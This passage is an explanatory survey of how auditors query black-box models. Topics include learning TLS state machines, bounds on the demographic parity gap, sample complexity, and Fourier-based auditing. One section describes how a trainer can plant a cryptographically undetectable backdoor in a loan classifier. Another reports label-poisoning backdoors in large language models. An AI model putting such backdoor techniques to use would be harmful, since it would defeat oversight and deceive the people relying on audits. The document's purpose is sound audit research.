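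These tests took place in a laboratory, but *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) tried the same approach on servers in use on the internet. Of 7,337 domains, 5,851 supported TLS on the usual port, and learning finished for 1,285 of those (22%). Network delays could make replies vary, as could different servers sharing one address. When a reply contradicted an earlier one, the learner repeated the query seven times and kept the most common answer. The researchers found 11 domains where an attacker could insert an extra opening message without the client noticing, and two with a flaw that could let an attacker decrypt data.

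Maehren and colleagues stress that a learned state machine is always a hypothesis about the real one. They also had to avoid overloading servers they didn't own. In a trial on their own OpenSSL server, they skipped message sequences whose outcome they could already infer, which cut connections for the first set of messages from 140,707 to 2,447.

### Checking a property before the copy is finished

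De Ruiter and Poll learned each machine first and looked for problems afterwards. An auditor who already knows which property to check can often stop much sooner. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, proposed to check the property on every intermediate copy, including early ones that are mostly wrong. For Java's server, the property could be "the server never accepts data before ChangeCipherSpec". Each round has two possible outcomes:

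- If the current copy violates the property, the auditor sends the offending sequence to the real system. If the real system does the same, the auditor has found a violation and can stop. If it doesn't, the copy was wrong, and the auditor uses the reply to improve it.
- If the current copy satisfies the property, the auditor tests the copy against the real system. A mismatch improves the copy, and the next round begins. If the tests find no mismatch, the audit ends without a violation.

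Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) published the first systematic test of this idea in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*. They simulated real protocol implementations and controllers using 77 models that earlier researchers had learned from those systems. For 118 violations in systems that they could also learn completely, black-box checking needed an average of 4,047 queries, compared with 251,733 when they learned the whole machine first. In the least favourable case, black-box checking needed 53% as many queries as learning the whole machine first.

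Black-box checking saves almost no queries when there is no violation to find. For the 43 fully learned systems that satisfied at least one property, the audit took 120,833 queries on average with black-box checking and 121,945 with full learning. The auditor can often find a violation with a rough copy, but needs a nearly complete one to report that there is none.

Even then, a clean result depends on an assumed maximum number of states. In the method of Peled and colleagues, each additional state the auditor allows for multiplies the bound on the final tests by roughly the number of possible inputs. With eight messages, allowing for three hidden states instead of two takes about eight times as many tests. They prove that no strategy can avoid this exponential growth in general. Their example is a machine that works like a combination lock, where one exact sequence leads to the faulty state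 and any wrong input sends it back to the start.

Peled and colleagues call such machines pathological and show that an auditor can find an error much faster in almost all randomly generated machines. This is reassuring about accidental flaws but less so about deliberate ones, because someone who wants to hide a behaviour can build a combination lock.

### How disagreements turn into an error in the gap

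A lender's model usually can't be recovered as a small state machine, so the auditor uses an approximate surrogate and measures its fidelity to the model. That fidelity limits how far the surrogate's demographic parity gap can be from the model's.

Let D be the share of all applicants on whom the surrogate ĥ and the model h disagree, and let D₀ and D₁ be the shares within each group. The groups make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the population, and p is the smaller of the two. The bound follows in three steps:

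1. In each group, the surrogate's approval rate differs from the model's by at most the share of disagreements, which is D₀ in one group and D₁ in the other.
2. The gap is one approval rate minus the other, so the surrogate's gap is off by at most D₀ + D₁.
3. The overall disagreement is D = p₀D₀ + p₁D₁. Neither p₀ nor p₁ is below p, so D is at least p(D₀ + D₁).

Together, these steps give

|μ(ĥ) − μ(h)| ≤ D₀ + D₁ ≤ D / p

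Ajarra and colleagues prove the outer inequality and cap the error at 1, because they report the gap without its sign. The table shows what the bound means for different sizes of the smaller group:

| Smaller group's share | Largest possible error at 98% fidelity | Fidelity that guarantees an error of at most 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 99% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 0.40 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1 (no guarantee) | 99.98% |

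A surrogate with 98% fidelity on 10,000 applicants disagrees with the lender's model on 200 of them. Suppose 500 of the applicants belong to a smaller group, and all 200 disagreements are members of that group whom the lender approves and the surrogate refuses. The surrogate's estimate of the group's approval rate is then too low by 200/500, or 0.40.

But this is the worst case. Suppose instead that the surrogate is wrong about 10 people in the smaller group and 190 in the larger one, and that in each group half the mistakes are false approvals and half are false refusals. The fidelity is still 98%, but both approval rates are exactly right, and so is the gap between them.

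An upper limit on the error can't show that the error is large, so the bound doesn't support the claim by Ajarra and colleagues that estimating a property through reconstruction "always incurs higher error". The second surrogate above is a counterexample, since its estimate has no error. Ajarra and colleagues are right that the guarantee is useless unless the surrogate's error rate is below the smaller group's share of the population. Reaching that level may take many queries when the minority is small.

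The number of queries needed depends on the class of models and on how the auditor chooses queries. Yan and Zhang use the same inequality to set a target error of at most pε, which is low enough to estimate the gap to within ε. With a 5% minority and ε = 0.02, the target is 0.1%. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate models, reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% took about ten times as many queries with random sampling, but only 46% more with CAL. A small minority therefore adds far more queries when the auditor samples at random.

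An auditor who can't rely on such a guarantee must measure the fidelity, and doing this separately for each group takes fewer applicants. To establish 99.9% overall fidelity with 95% confidence, the auditor would need 2,995 randomly chosen applicants without a disagreement. But the gap is also within 0.02 if the surrogate errs on at most 1% of each group, and establishing that takes only 368 applicants from each group without a disagreement, or 736 in total.

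This bound applies to population averages, and other properties need different bounds. To measure feature sensitivity, for example to gender, the auditor compares the surrogate's decisions for each applicant before and after changing the applicant's gender. The surrogate can get this comparison wrong only if it is wrong about the original applicant or the altered one. The error is therefore at most the sum of the disagreement rates on the two sets, so the auditor has to test fidelity on both. A claim about every possible applicant requires 100% fidelity.

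### When the applicants change

A surrogate's fidelity applies only to the distribution of inputs on which the auditor measured it. Suppose people under 25 make up 2% of applicants during the audit, and the surrogate's output differs from the model's for all of them but for no one else. Its fidelity is 98%. If the lender then advertises to students and under-25s rise to 20% of applicants, the fidelity falls to 80%, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed.

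If no kind of applicant becomes more than k times as common, the disagreement rate can rise to at most k times its old value. In the example, k is 10, and the rate rises from 2% to 20%. This limit doesn't apply to kinds of applicants that didn't exist in the old population, so the auditor has to query some of them.

### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find with queries

Random tests are also weak at finding rare behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases an auditor cannot do better by choosing queries cleverly.

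In one example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's decision. It then sells customers a service that alters a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank approves it.

The backdoor relies on a digital signature scheme. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the signed input specifies; otherwise, it decides as before. Applications must contain enough adjustable detail to hold a signature, so this may not work on a form with a few short fields.

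The theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm that can query both the original and the altered model will find even one input on which they differ, except with negligible probability. To find one, the algorithm would have to forge a signature. The formal definition of black-box undetectability compares what any efficient auditor A concludes in the two cases:

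|Pr(A reports a backdoor | original model) − Pr(A reports a backdoor | altered model)| is negligible

Here "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the length of the key. Reconstruction is one procedure A could use, so it can't help detect a backdoor. The auditor would almost certainly end up with the same surrogate whether or not the model had one.

The theorem barely affects an estimate of the demographic parity gap. Signed applications almost never arise by chance, so the estimate remains correct for ordinary applicants. But the auditor can't use queries to support a claim such as "the model never approves anyone with debts above 100,000".

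Assuming that the model is linear, for example, would rule out the backdoor, because a linear classifier can't check signatures. But queries can't confirm that assumption, because a linear classifier with an added backdoor looks linear on every input the auditor can find.

Someone with the model's weights may be able to spot the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. These backdoors work for two training methods that start from random features, one of which produces ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems, including some about lattices, are hard to solve. For these models, even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

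Some backdoors are easier to recover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who install a secret trigger only through the labels of training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from these examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no effective backdoor that the defender could not recover.

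This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because Goldwasser and colleagues' attackers use other means, such as the weights or the random numbers. The result is also of limited use to an auditor who can only query the model, because Kaneko's defender can inspect the whole model and already has examples of inputs that set off the trigger.

### What the model's behaviour leaves open

Even a copy that matches the model on every input reproduces only its decisions, and models developed in different ways can make the same decisions. One lender might write the rule about income and debts by hand, while another might arrive at the same rule by training a model on ten years of its own loan decisions. An auditor who reconstructs both gets the same copy, and can't tell from it whether the second lender had the right to use its data or whether those past decisions were biased.

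Intent is hard to infer from a copy. If a model counts a postcode against applicants, the lender may have wanted to exclude a minority, or the postcode may have predicted defaults in the training data. An auditor can use the copy to measure the effect on each group, but needs documents and witnesses for evidence of motive.

The auditor also can't judge whether the decisions are correct without knowing what happened to the applicants. Suppose a lender approves 80% of one group and 60% of another. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second would fail to repay, the lender may have refused exactly the right people. If 20% of each group would fail to repay, the lender has wrongly refused at least 20% of the second group. The model, its copy and the 0.20 gap in approval rates are the same in both cases. Repayment records would help distinguish the two cases, but the lender has them only for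 people it approved.

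## Estimating a property directly, and when that is cheaper

An auditor who needs only the gap in approval rates can estimate it by querying the lender's model on randomly chosen applicants, without building a copy. The number of queries then depends on how precise the estimate has to be, not on how complicated the model is.

Suppose the lender approves a share r of one group. For an applicant drawn at random from that group, the answer behaves like the toss of a coin that lands on "approve" with probability r. Among n such applicants, the share of approvals has a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n). With n applicants from each of two groups, the standard deviation of the estimated gap is at most 1/√(2n). About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value, so the auditor needs

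1.96/√(2n) ≤ ε, or n ≥ 1.92/ε²

For ε = 0.05, that is 769 applicants per group. This calculation treats the estimate as normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need that assumption, but it gives larger numbers:

| Method | Queries per group for a gap within 0.05 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 769 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference between the groups | 1,476 |
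| Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each group separately | 3,506 |

The last method estimates each approval rate to within 0.025 and allows each a 2.5% chance of failing. It protects against both estimates having the maximum error in opposite directions, which rarely happens. For a single gap, 1,476 queries per group give a full guarantee. In most audits, 769 per group would be enough, and fewer if approvals are rare. With approval rates of 10% and 20%, the normal approximation requires only 385 per group, but the auditor would need a small pilot sample to know that in advance.

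### Many groups and many questions

With k groups, the auditor may want every pairwise gap to be within ε at the same time. It then has to estimate each group's rate to within ε/2 and divide the failure probability among the groups, which takes 2·ln(2k/δ)/ε² queries per group. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Groups | Queries per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,506 | 7,012 |
| 10 | 4,794 | 47,940 |
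| 100 | 6,636 | 663,600 |

Combining two sexes, five age bands and ten regions gives an auditor 100 groups. The total number of queries grows slightly faster than the number of groups, because an answer about one group provides no information about another. Overlapping groups need fewer queries. If the auditor compares sexes and age bands separately, a query about a 30-year-old woman counts towards both comparisons.

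An auditor can use the same queries to answer many questions about the same groups, so the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of questions. Suppose the regulator has 100 simple scoring rules and wants to know, for each rule, whether the lender departs from it more often for women than for men. The auditor can compare each of the lender's answers with all 100 rules. For m such questions, the auditor needs ln(2m/δ)/ε² queries per group, because each estimate may fail with probability only δ/m. One question takes 1,476 queries per group, 100 questions take 3,318, and 10,000 questions take 5,160. Yan and Zhang use the same argument to show that one well-chosen list of applicants, of length on the order of ln|H|/ε², gives an accurate gap for every model in a finite class H.

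The auditor must choose its questions before it sees the answers. If it makes 100 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss is 99.4%. If it then picks out the most striking difference, it is likely to pick one of the misses. To investigate a question that comes up later, the auditor should draw a new sample or use a surrogate, if it has an accurate one.

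### Finding the boundary of a linear classifier

Random sampling takes many queries when the estimate has to be very precise, on the order of 1/ε² for an error of ε. Yan and Zhang worked out how many queries an auditor needs when the lender uses a linear classifier with d features, assuming that the features in each group follow a multivariate normal distribution the auditor knows. The auditor can search for the classifier's boundary with about d queries or use random sampling, and the number needed is on the order of min(d, 1/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

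The search handles one group at a time. The auditor rescales the features so that, within the group, they are uncorrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average applicant is then at the origin, and the approval rate depends only on the boundary's distance r from the origin and on which side the lender approves. The rate is Φ(r), the share of a standard normal distribution below r, if the lender approves the average applicant, and Φ(−r) if it refuses.

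The auditor doesn't know in which direction the boundary is closest, so it can't measure r directly. But it can move along each axis until the decision changes. If the boundary crosses the axes at m₁, …, m_d, then

1/r² = 1/m₁² + … + 1/m_d²

For example, with two features and crossings at 1.5 and 2, r is 1.2. If the lender approves the average applicant, it approves 88.5% of the group.

Let η = ε/2 be the error allowed in each group's approval rate. The auditor proceeds as follows:

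1. It queries the average applicant.
2. On each axis, it queries two invented applicants at a distance of α = √(2d·ln(1/η)) in opposite directions. If the two decisions match on every axis, the boundary is so far away that the approval rate is within η of 0 or 1, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, it queries two applicants on each axis at a much larger distance, β. If their decisions match, the boundary crosses that axis too far away to matter, and the auditor ignores the axis.
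4. On each remaining axis, it uses binary search to locate the crossing to within η.
5. It calculates r from the crossings, and the approval rate from r.

The auditor then does the same for the other group and subtracts one rate from the other. In each group, the search takes

1 + 4d + d·log₂(β/η) queries, where β = 2·d^(5/2)·(ln(1/η))^(3/4)/√η

This table compares the search with random sampling, using Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence. The last column gives the number of features at which the two methods take about the same number of queries.

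| Error in the gap, ε | Boundary search with 50 features, per group | Random sampling, per group | Break-even number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,340 | 369 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 1,426 | 1,476 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 1,620 | 36,889 | about 860 |

Each further halving of the search's error adds fewer than two queries per axis. The search also involves no randomness, so an unlucky sample can't make it fail.

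In practice, though, the auditor would have trouble submitting the queries. With 50 features and ε = 0.10, step 2 uses applicants 17 standard deviations from the average, and step 3 uses applicants 360,000 standard deviations away. No real lender would accept such applications. Yes/no features also can't follow a normal distribution.

The boundary search is a form of reconstruction because the crossings determine the whole decision rule, apart from the axes the auditor ignored. The auditor could apply this rule to real applicant records instead of relying on the formula for normal distributions. So for this kind of model, the auditor can either learn nearly the whole classifier or sample at random. Yan and Zhang prove that no method can beat the better of these two by more than logarithmic factors.

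The proof considers a lender that refuses everyone in one group and has random weights for the other. The lender has two versions, and in one the weights are typically slightly larger, which brings the boundary closer and raises the approval rate. The auditor has to tell the versions apart, but each query reveals information about the weights in only one new direction. Detecting a relative difference of ε in the typical size of the weights therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, or d if that is smaller, because there are only d directions. In the proof, the auditor sees the exact weighted total instead of only the decision, so the limit would still apply to an auditor with access to scores.

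### When knowing the class doesn't help

Yan and Zhang prove a similar limit for any hypothesis class with a large VC dimension, d. For some population and some model in the class, an auditor that makes fewer than order min(d, 1/ε²) queries misses the true gap by more than ε with probability above 1/8. The limit applies to every method, including those that choose each query based on earlier answers.

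The hard case uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One of them represents everyone in the first group, and the others are equally common in the second. For each of the others, the lender tosses a slightly biased coin once and keeps the result as its decision. The auditor then can't use the decision about one applicant to predict any other, so the best it can do is count approvals, as in random sampling. If d is much larger than 1/ε², knowing the class doesn't help. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, this applies to any target much less precise than ±0.001.

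Both limits describe how the number of queries grows, but their constants are too small to use for planning. For ε = 0.01 and a very large d, the general proof rules out only audits that use about four queries or fewer. For the same ε, the proof for linear classifiers doesn't rule out even an audit that uses one query.

Calculating the hard case directly gives a more realistic number. Suppose the lender has decided by coin toss for a huge number of applicants, and the approval rate is either just under 49% or just over 51%. An auditor who can estimate the rate to within 0.01 can tell which. Doing so with at most a 5% chance of error in either case takes about 6,800 queries, whichever applicants the auditor chooses. Random sampling with the normal approximation takes 9,604, so a better method could reduce the number of queries by at most about 30%.

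This is a worst case, and real models are more regular. A neural network's decisions for two similar applicants are usually related, and an auditor who could describe that relationship might need fewer queries. But the auditor would have to justify the description, whereas random sampling needs no assumption about the model.

This works only if the auditor chooses applicants at random. Suppose a group has 1,000 different applicants, and the lender could approve any subset of them. An auditor can estimate the approval rate to within 0.25 at 95% confidence with 30 random queries, but would need about 500 to get the same precision from a fixed list. With a shorter list, the auditor couldn't distinguish a lender that refuses everyone from one that refuses everyone on the list and approves everyone else, who make up more than half the group.

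### Yes/no tests

Some auditors only need to know whether a model has a certain property. Computer scientists call this problem property testing, and Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron connected it to machine learning in 1998. A tester must accept a model that has the property and reject one that is far from having it, meaning that more than a fraction ε of the model's answers would have to change for it to have the property. The tester may accept or reject models in between.

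Testing a property directly can take far fewer queries than learning the model. Suppose a lender claims that its model uses only 20 of the 500 yes/no fields on its application form but doesn't say which. To learn the model, an auditor would have to find the 20 fields and then work out the decision for each of their 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. To test the claim, the auditor can divide the fields at random into small batches and redraw all the fields in one batch at once. If the decision changes, the batch contains at least one field that matters. Finding 21 such batches disproves the claim. The best known testers for k-juntas, functions that depend on at most k of their inputs, need on the order of k·log k + k/ε queries, however many fields the form has. For k = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is a few hundred, before constant factors.

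An auditor can also test whether a model is a linear classifier. For normally distributed features, the number of queries the test needs depends only on the tolerance ε, whereas learning the classifier takes more queries with every added feature. An auditor could therefore use the test to check the hypothesis class before starting a reconstruction. The test wouldn't rule out the hidden backdoors described earlier.

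A yes/no test saves queries when a single counterexample is enough to answer the question. In the audit of feature sensitivity by Yadav and colleagues, about 300 pairs of applicants were enough to tell whether a model never treats the two applicants in a pair differently or does so at least 1% of the time. Estimating the share of pairs treated differently to within one percentage point would take 18,445 pairs by Hoeffding's inequality.

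No single decision can prove that a gap in approval rates exists, so testing for a gap saves far fewer queries. To distinguish a gap of zero from one of 0.10 or more, the auditor still has to estimate the gap to within about 0.05. If the auditor knows which group might be worse off, this takes 1,199 queries per group instead of 1,476. Yan and Zhang point out that an auditor could in principle turn a set of tests into an estimate by testing whether the gap is between 0 and ε, between ε and 2ε, and so on, but they knew of no efficient test for these ranges.

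Some properties can also be estimated with fewer queries than it takes to learn the model. Yan and Zhang mention work by Dicker and by Kong and Valiant on estimating how accurately the best linear formula can predict a number from d features. Learning the formula takes on the order of d examples, but estimating its accuracy takes only about √d.

An auditor could use this to estimate how well a linear surrogate would match a lender's scores before building one. Suppose the features are independent and both features and scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For any two applicants, the auditor multiplies the product of their scores by the dot product of their features. On average, this gives the share of the variation in scores that the best linear surrogate would explain. One pair gives a very noisy estimate, but 100 applicants form 4,950 pairs to average. About 100 applicants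 can therefore be enough to estimate the accuracy of a formula with 10,000 weights, though they are far too few to learn the weights.

### The Active Fourier Auditor

Ajarra and colleagues developed the Active Fourier Auditor (AFA) to estimate several properties at once without assuming a hypothesis class or copying the whole model. AFA breaks the model into simple components, searches for the large ones, and calculates the properties from them.

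In the basic version, every feature is either +1 or −1, and so is the decision, with +1 for an approval. For each subset S of the features, ψ_S(x) is the product of the features in S, and for the empty set it is 1. If all combinations of features are equally common, any model is a weighted sum of these products:

h(x) = Σ ĥ(S)·ψ_S(x), where ĥ(S) is the average of h(x)·ψ_S(x) over all applicants

The weights ĥ(S) are called Fourier coefficients, and their squares add up to 1. For other populations, Ajarra and colleagues use an adjusted set of products.

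Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a high income (x₁ = 1) and no debts (x₂ = 1). Its model is

h(x) = −0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂

An applicant with both advantages gets −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and everyone else gets −1. The four squares are 0.25 each.

With 20 features, there are more than a million subsets, too many to check one by one. But since the squares add up to 1, at most 100 coefficients can be as large as 0.1 in absolute value. AFA looks for the large ones with a method from cryptography, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm:

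1. The auditor starts with all subsets in one bucket.
2. It splits the bucket into subsets that contain the first feature and subsets that don't, and estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each half.
3. It discards any half whose sum is below a threshold.
4. It splits the remaining buckets by the next feature, and continues until each bucket contains a single subset.

If the lender in the example collects 20 features but uses only income and debts, at most four buckets remain after each round, so the auditor needs at most 160 estimates to find the four nonzero coefficients.

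The estimates take many queries. In the standard version of the algorithm, the auditor invents pairs of applicants who match on all features that it hasn't yet considered, and averages products of their decisions. Each estimate has to distinguish a sum of 0 from one of 0.25. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,122 pairs per round are enough to do this reliably in all 160 estimates. That comes to 44,880 queries over 20 rounds, although the bound is cautious.

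In return, AFA can give the auditor a surrogate for the model as well as an estimate of the property. If the coefficients it has found account for 95% of the sum of all the squared coefficients, their weighted sum has the same sign as the model's decision for at least 95% of applicants. AFA is therefore less of an alternative to reconstruction than it first appears.

### Checking the formulas and error tables

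Ajarra and colleagues define robustness as the probability that a decision changes when noise alters the applicant's features. Each feature stays the same with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and flips with probability (1 − ρ)/2. If y is the altered version of x, the average of h(x)·h(y) is Σ ρ^|S|·ĥ(S)², where |S| is the number of features in S. The product h(x)·h(y) is 1 if the decision stays the same and −1 if it changes, so its average is also 1 − 2·Pr(change). Therefore,

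Pr(change) = (1 − Σ ρ^|S|·ĥ(S)²)/2

Ajarra and colleagues instead equate the probability with the sum itself, and the version they published in April 2025 also contains this mistake. For the lender that looks at income and debts, with ρ = 0.5, the sum is 0.5625, while the true probability of a change is about 0.219. For a lender that approves everyone, the published formula gives a probability of 1, even though the decisions never change. The mistake is easy to correct once the auditor has the coefficients. The formula for individual fairness, which allows only some features to flip, needs the same correction.

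The published formula for the demographic parity gap, which gives the gap as a solution of a quadratic equation, is also wrong. If the two groups in the example are high-income and low-income applicants, the true gap is 0.5, because the lender approves half of the high-income applicants and none of the low-income ones. The formula's solutions are 1.87 and −1.87, but no gap can be larger than 1.

This is exactly the coefficient of x₁, and the same is true whenever the two groups are equally large. An auditor could estimate that coefficient without searching for others, but the estimate is an average over random applicants. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes 2,952 queries to get within 0.05, the same total as direct estimation, so Fourier analysis saves no queries in estimating the gap. The bound that Ajarra and colleagues prove for AFA's estimate of the gap also grows with 1/ε².

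Ajarra and colleagues claim that the number of queries needed for robustness and individual fairness grows with 1/ε. This can't be true for all models. Suppose a lender with 20 yes/no features has decided each of the million or so possible applications at random, with an approval rate of either 24% or 27%. At ρ = 0.3, noise almost always produces a different application, so the probability that it changes the decision is about 36.5% for the first rate and 39.4% for the second. Estimating this probability to within 0.01 is enough to tell the two lenders apart, and telling them apart takes at least about 2,300 queries. Halving both the error and the difference between the lenders makes that number about four times as large, so it grows with 1/ε². In the extended version of the paper, they derive the 1/ε rate by applying Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent observations, to products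 that aren't independent.

Their experiments compare AFA with random sampling. These are the average errors over ten runs for a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data, with 1,000 samples:

| Property and method | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, random sampling | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.299 |
| Robustness, AFA | 0.016 | 0.078 | 0.139 |
| Individual fairness, random sampling | 0.036 | 0.309 | 0.248 |
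| Individual fairness, AFA | 0.029 | 0.047 | 0.092 |

AFA has the smaller error in every case, but the errors for random sampling are far too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 random pairs, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most about 0.043 at 95% confidence, or 0.061 if the 1,000 samples were only 500 pairs. An average error of 0.333 is more than five times the larger bound.

Part of the explanation may be that random sampling counts actual changes in decisions, as the extended version describes, while the reference value comes from the incorrect formula. But this doesn't explain why the error in robustness rises from 0.033 to 0.333 when ρ goes from 0.25 to 0.30. Under either formula, the true value can change by at most 0.05 between those two settings, so there is probably another mistake in the experiment.

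For the demographic parity gap, Ajarra and colleagues report that AFA had the lowest error in all nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of model. But three of the nine have the same pair of errors, 0.077 for random sampling and 0.006 for AFA, and another two share the pair 0.225 and 0.147. Averages over ten runs on different datasets are very unlikely to match to three decimal places, so some of these figures may have been copied by mistake. Until someone repeats the experiments with the corrected formulas, these results aren't good evidence that AFA needs fewer queries than random sampling.

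## Querying only until the property is fixed

An auditor can use a hypothesis class without learning the whole model. It tracks the version space, as in reconstruction, but stops once the surviving models all have nearly the same gap in approval rates. When the μ-diameter is at most 2ε, the midpoint between the largest and smallest remaining gaps is within ε of the lender's gap, however many models are left. In the earlier example with 101 possible thresholds, this took four queries for ε = 0.05, while identifying the threshold took seven. The estimate stays valid if the lender later switches to another surviving model, because it is within ε of every surviving model's gap.

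This goal changes which queries are worth making. Suppose the auditor knows the lender's model except for its policy on four kinds of applicants. The lender either approves or refuses everyone of a given kind, and no applicant belongs to two kinds. Each policy can change the gap by a different amount:

| Kind of applicant | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| No credit history | 0.20 |
| Self-employed | 0.05 |
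| New to the country | 0.03 |
| Retired | 0.01 |

There are 16 possible models, and identifying the right one takes four queries, one for each kind of applicant. The queries can come in any order, because each one rules out half of the remaining models. Order does matter for estimating the gap, which varies over a range of 0.29 across the 16 models. One query about an applicant without a credit history reduces this range to 0.09, which is narrow enough for ε = 0.05. An auditor who asked about the other three kinds first would still have a range of 0.20 after three queries.

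*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) studied an older form of this idea, in which the tester sorts all hypotheses into classes in advance and tests only until it knows which class contains the true one. Binary search ignores these classes when it chooses a test, so the paper proposes an algorithm, EC², that picks tests to reduce uncertainty about the class. An auditor could sort models by their gaps in the same way, for example into 0 to 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.20. But if the remaining models had gaps from 0.09 to 0.11, the auditor would need more queries to choose between the two classes, although it could already report 0.10 with an error of at most 0.01. The μ-diameter avoids this problem because it has no fixed boundaries.

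### The fewest queries that always suffice

Yan and Zhang define Cost(V) as the number of further queries the auditor needs in the worst case when V is the current version space:

Cost(V) = 0, if diam_μ(V) ≤ 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of (max over y of Cost(V[(x, y)])), otherwise

Here V[(x, y)] is the set of models in V that answer y to query x. For each possible query, the auditor considers the answer that would leave more work, then picks the query for which that work is smallest.

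With four unknown policies, the auditor can calculate this by hand, starting from the end. For ε = 0.03, the μ-diameter has to fall to 0.06:

- If only the policies on new arrivals and retired people are unknown, the μ-diameter is 0.04, so the cost is 0.
- If the policy on self-employed people is also unknown, the μ-diameter is 0.09. A query about a self-employed applicant reduces it to 0.04, so the cost is 1.
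- If all four are unknown, the μ-diameter is 0.29. A query about an applicant without a credit history leads to the previous case, so the cost is 2.

An auditor who began with a retired applicant would need three queries.

The formula also describes a game between the auditor and an adversary who answers the queries. The adversary may give any answer if at least one model in the class fits all its answers so far, so it doesn't have to choose a model in advance. It tries to make the game last as long as possible. The game ends when the μ-diameter is at most 2ε. Suppose thresholds 1 to 26 are left in the earlier example, and the auditor queries a score of 5. An approval would leave thresholds 1 to 5, whose gaps span only 0.04, and end the game. So the adversary refuses, which leaves thresholds 6 to 26, whose gaps span 0.20. If the auditor queries a score near the middle of the range, both answers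 shorten the game about equally.

An auditor who always picks the query that minimizes the worst-case number of queries still needed will make at most Cost(H) queries, where H is the whole hypothesis class. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method can guarantee an error of at most ε with fewer. If a method stops earlier, the adversary can answer so that two models consistent with the answers have gaps that differ by more than 2ε. A deterministic method would make the same queries and report the same number for both models, and no number is within ε of both gaps.

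This result doesn't cover methods that choose applicants at random. Those methods can need far fewer queries, as in the earlier example of a lender who could approve any subset of 1,000 applicants. But random choice doesn't help an auditor who uses the stopping rule, because when the class is that rich, the μ-diameter stays large until the auditor has queried about half the group.

Yan and Zhang compare Cost(H) with the two other routes by turning each into a deterministic method, which can't use fewer queries than the optimal one. For sampling, they use the list described earlier, which works for every model in the class, so Cost(H) is at most of order ln|H|/ε². For a million models and ε = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that such a list exists with 5,804 applicants per group, compared with 1,476 random applicants per group for direct estimation at 95% confidence.

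The comparison uses the earlier version of CAL, without randomness. If neither group is very small, the optimal method therefore never needs more queries than CAL's guarantee allows, up to a constant factor, and it may need far fewer. In Hira and colleagues' case with 100 applicants, the optimal method needs no queries for ε = 0.02, while CAL needs 100.

Cost(H) is hard to compute. Each policy in the first example can be unknown, known to be an approval or known to be a refusal, so 20 policies produce about 3.5 billion possible version spaces. Yan and Zhang prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3·ln|H|, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even if the auditor can list every model and every applicant. For a million models, the factor is about four.

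Their proof uses set cover, a known hard problem that asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Suppose the lender refuses everyone, and the auditor has to rule out n other models, each of which approves somebody. A refusal rules out all the models that would have approved that applicant. To finish with the fewest queries, the auditor must find the smallest group of applicants whose refusals rule out all n models, which is a set cover problem.

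### An algorithm that avoids listing the models

Yan and Zhang therefore give a second algorithm, which relies on two standard tools. The first is a learner that proposes a model based on the answers so far and makes at most M wrong predictions. For example, a learner that always predicts the majority decision of the models consistent with the answers so far has M = log₂|H|, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. The second is a training method that can fit a model to one dataset while keeping its decisions on another fixed.

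The algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner proposes a model.
2. The auditor starts an empty list of applicants. Among all models in the class that agree with the proposed model on this list, it finds the one with the largest gap and the one with the smallest.
3. If these two gaps differ by more than 2ε, the auditor adds applicants on whom at least one of the two extreme models disagrees with the proposed model. It then searches for the extremes again.
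4. Once the two gaps differ by at most 2ε, the auditor queries the lender's model on everyone on the list.
5. If all the answers match the proposed model, the auditor reports the midpoint of the two gaps and stops. If any answer differs, the learner uses it to propose a better model, and the auditor starts a new list.

The auditor makes no queries until step 4. By then, the list is sufficient to test the proposed model. If the lender's model makes the same decisions on the list as the proposed model, the gap of the lender's model must lie between the two extremes.

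To find the largest gap, the auditor trains a model to approve everyone in one group and refuse everyone in the other, while keeping its decisions on the list fixed. The auditor gives both groups the same total weight in training, whatever their size. Swapping the groups' roles gives the smallest gap.

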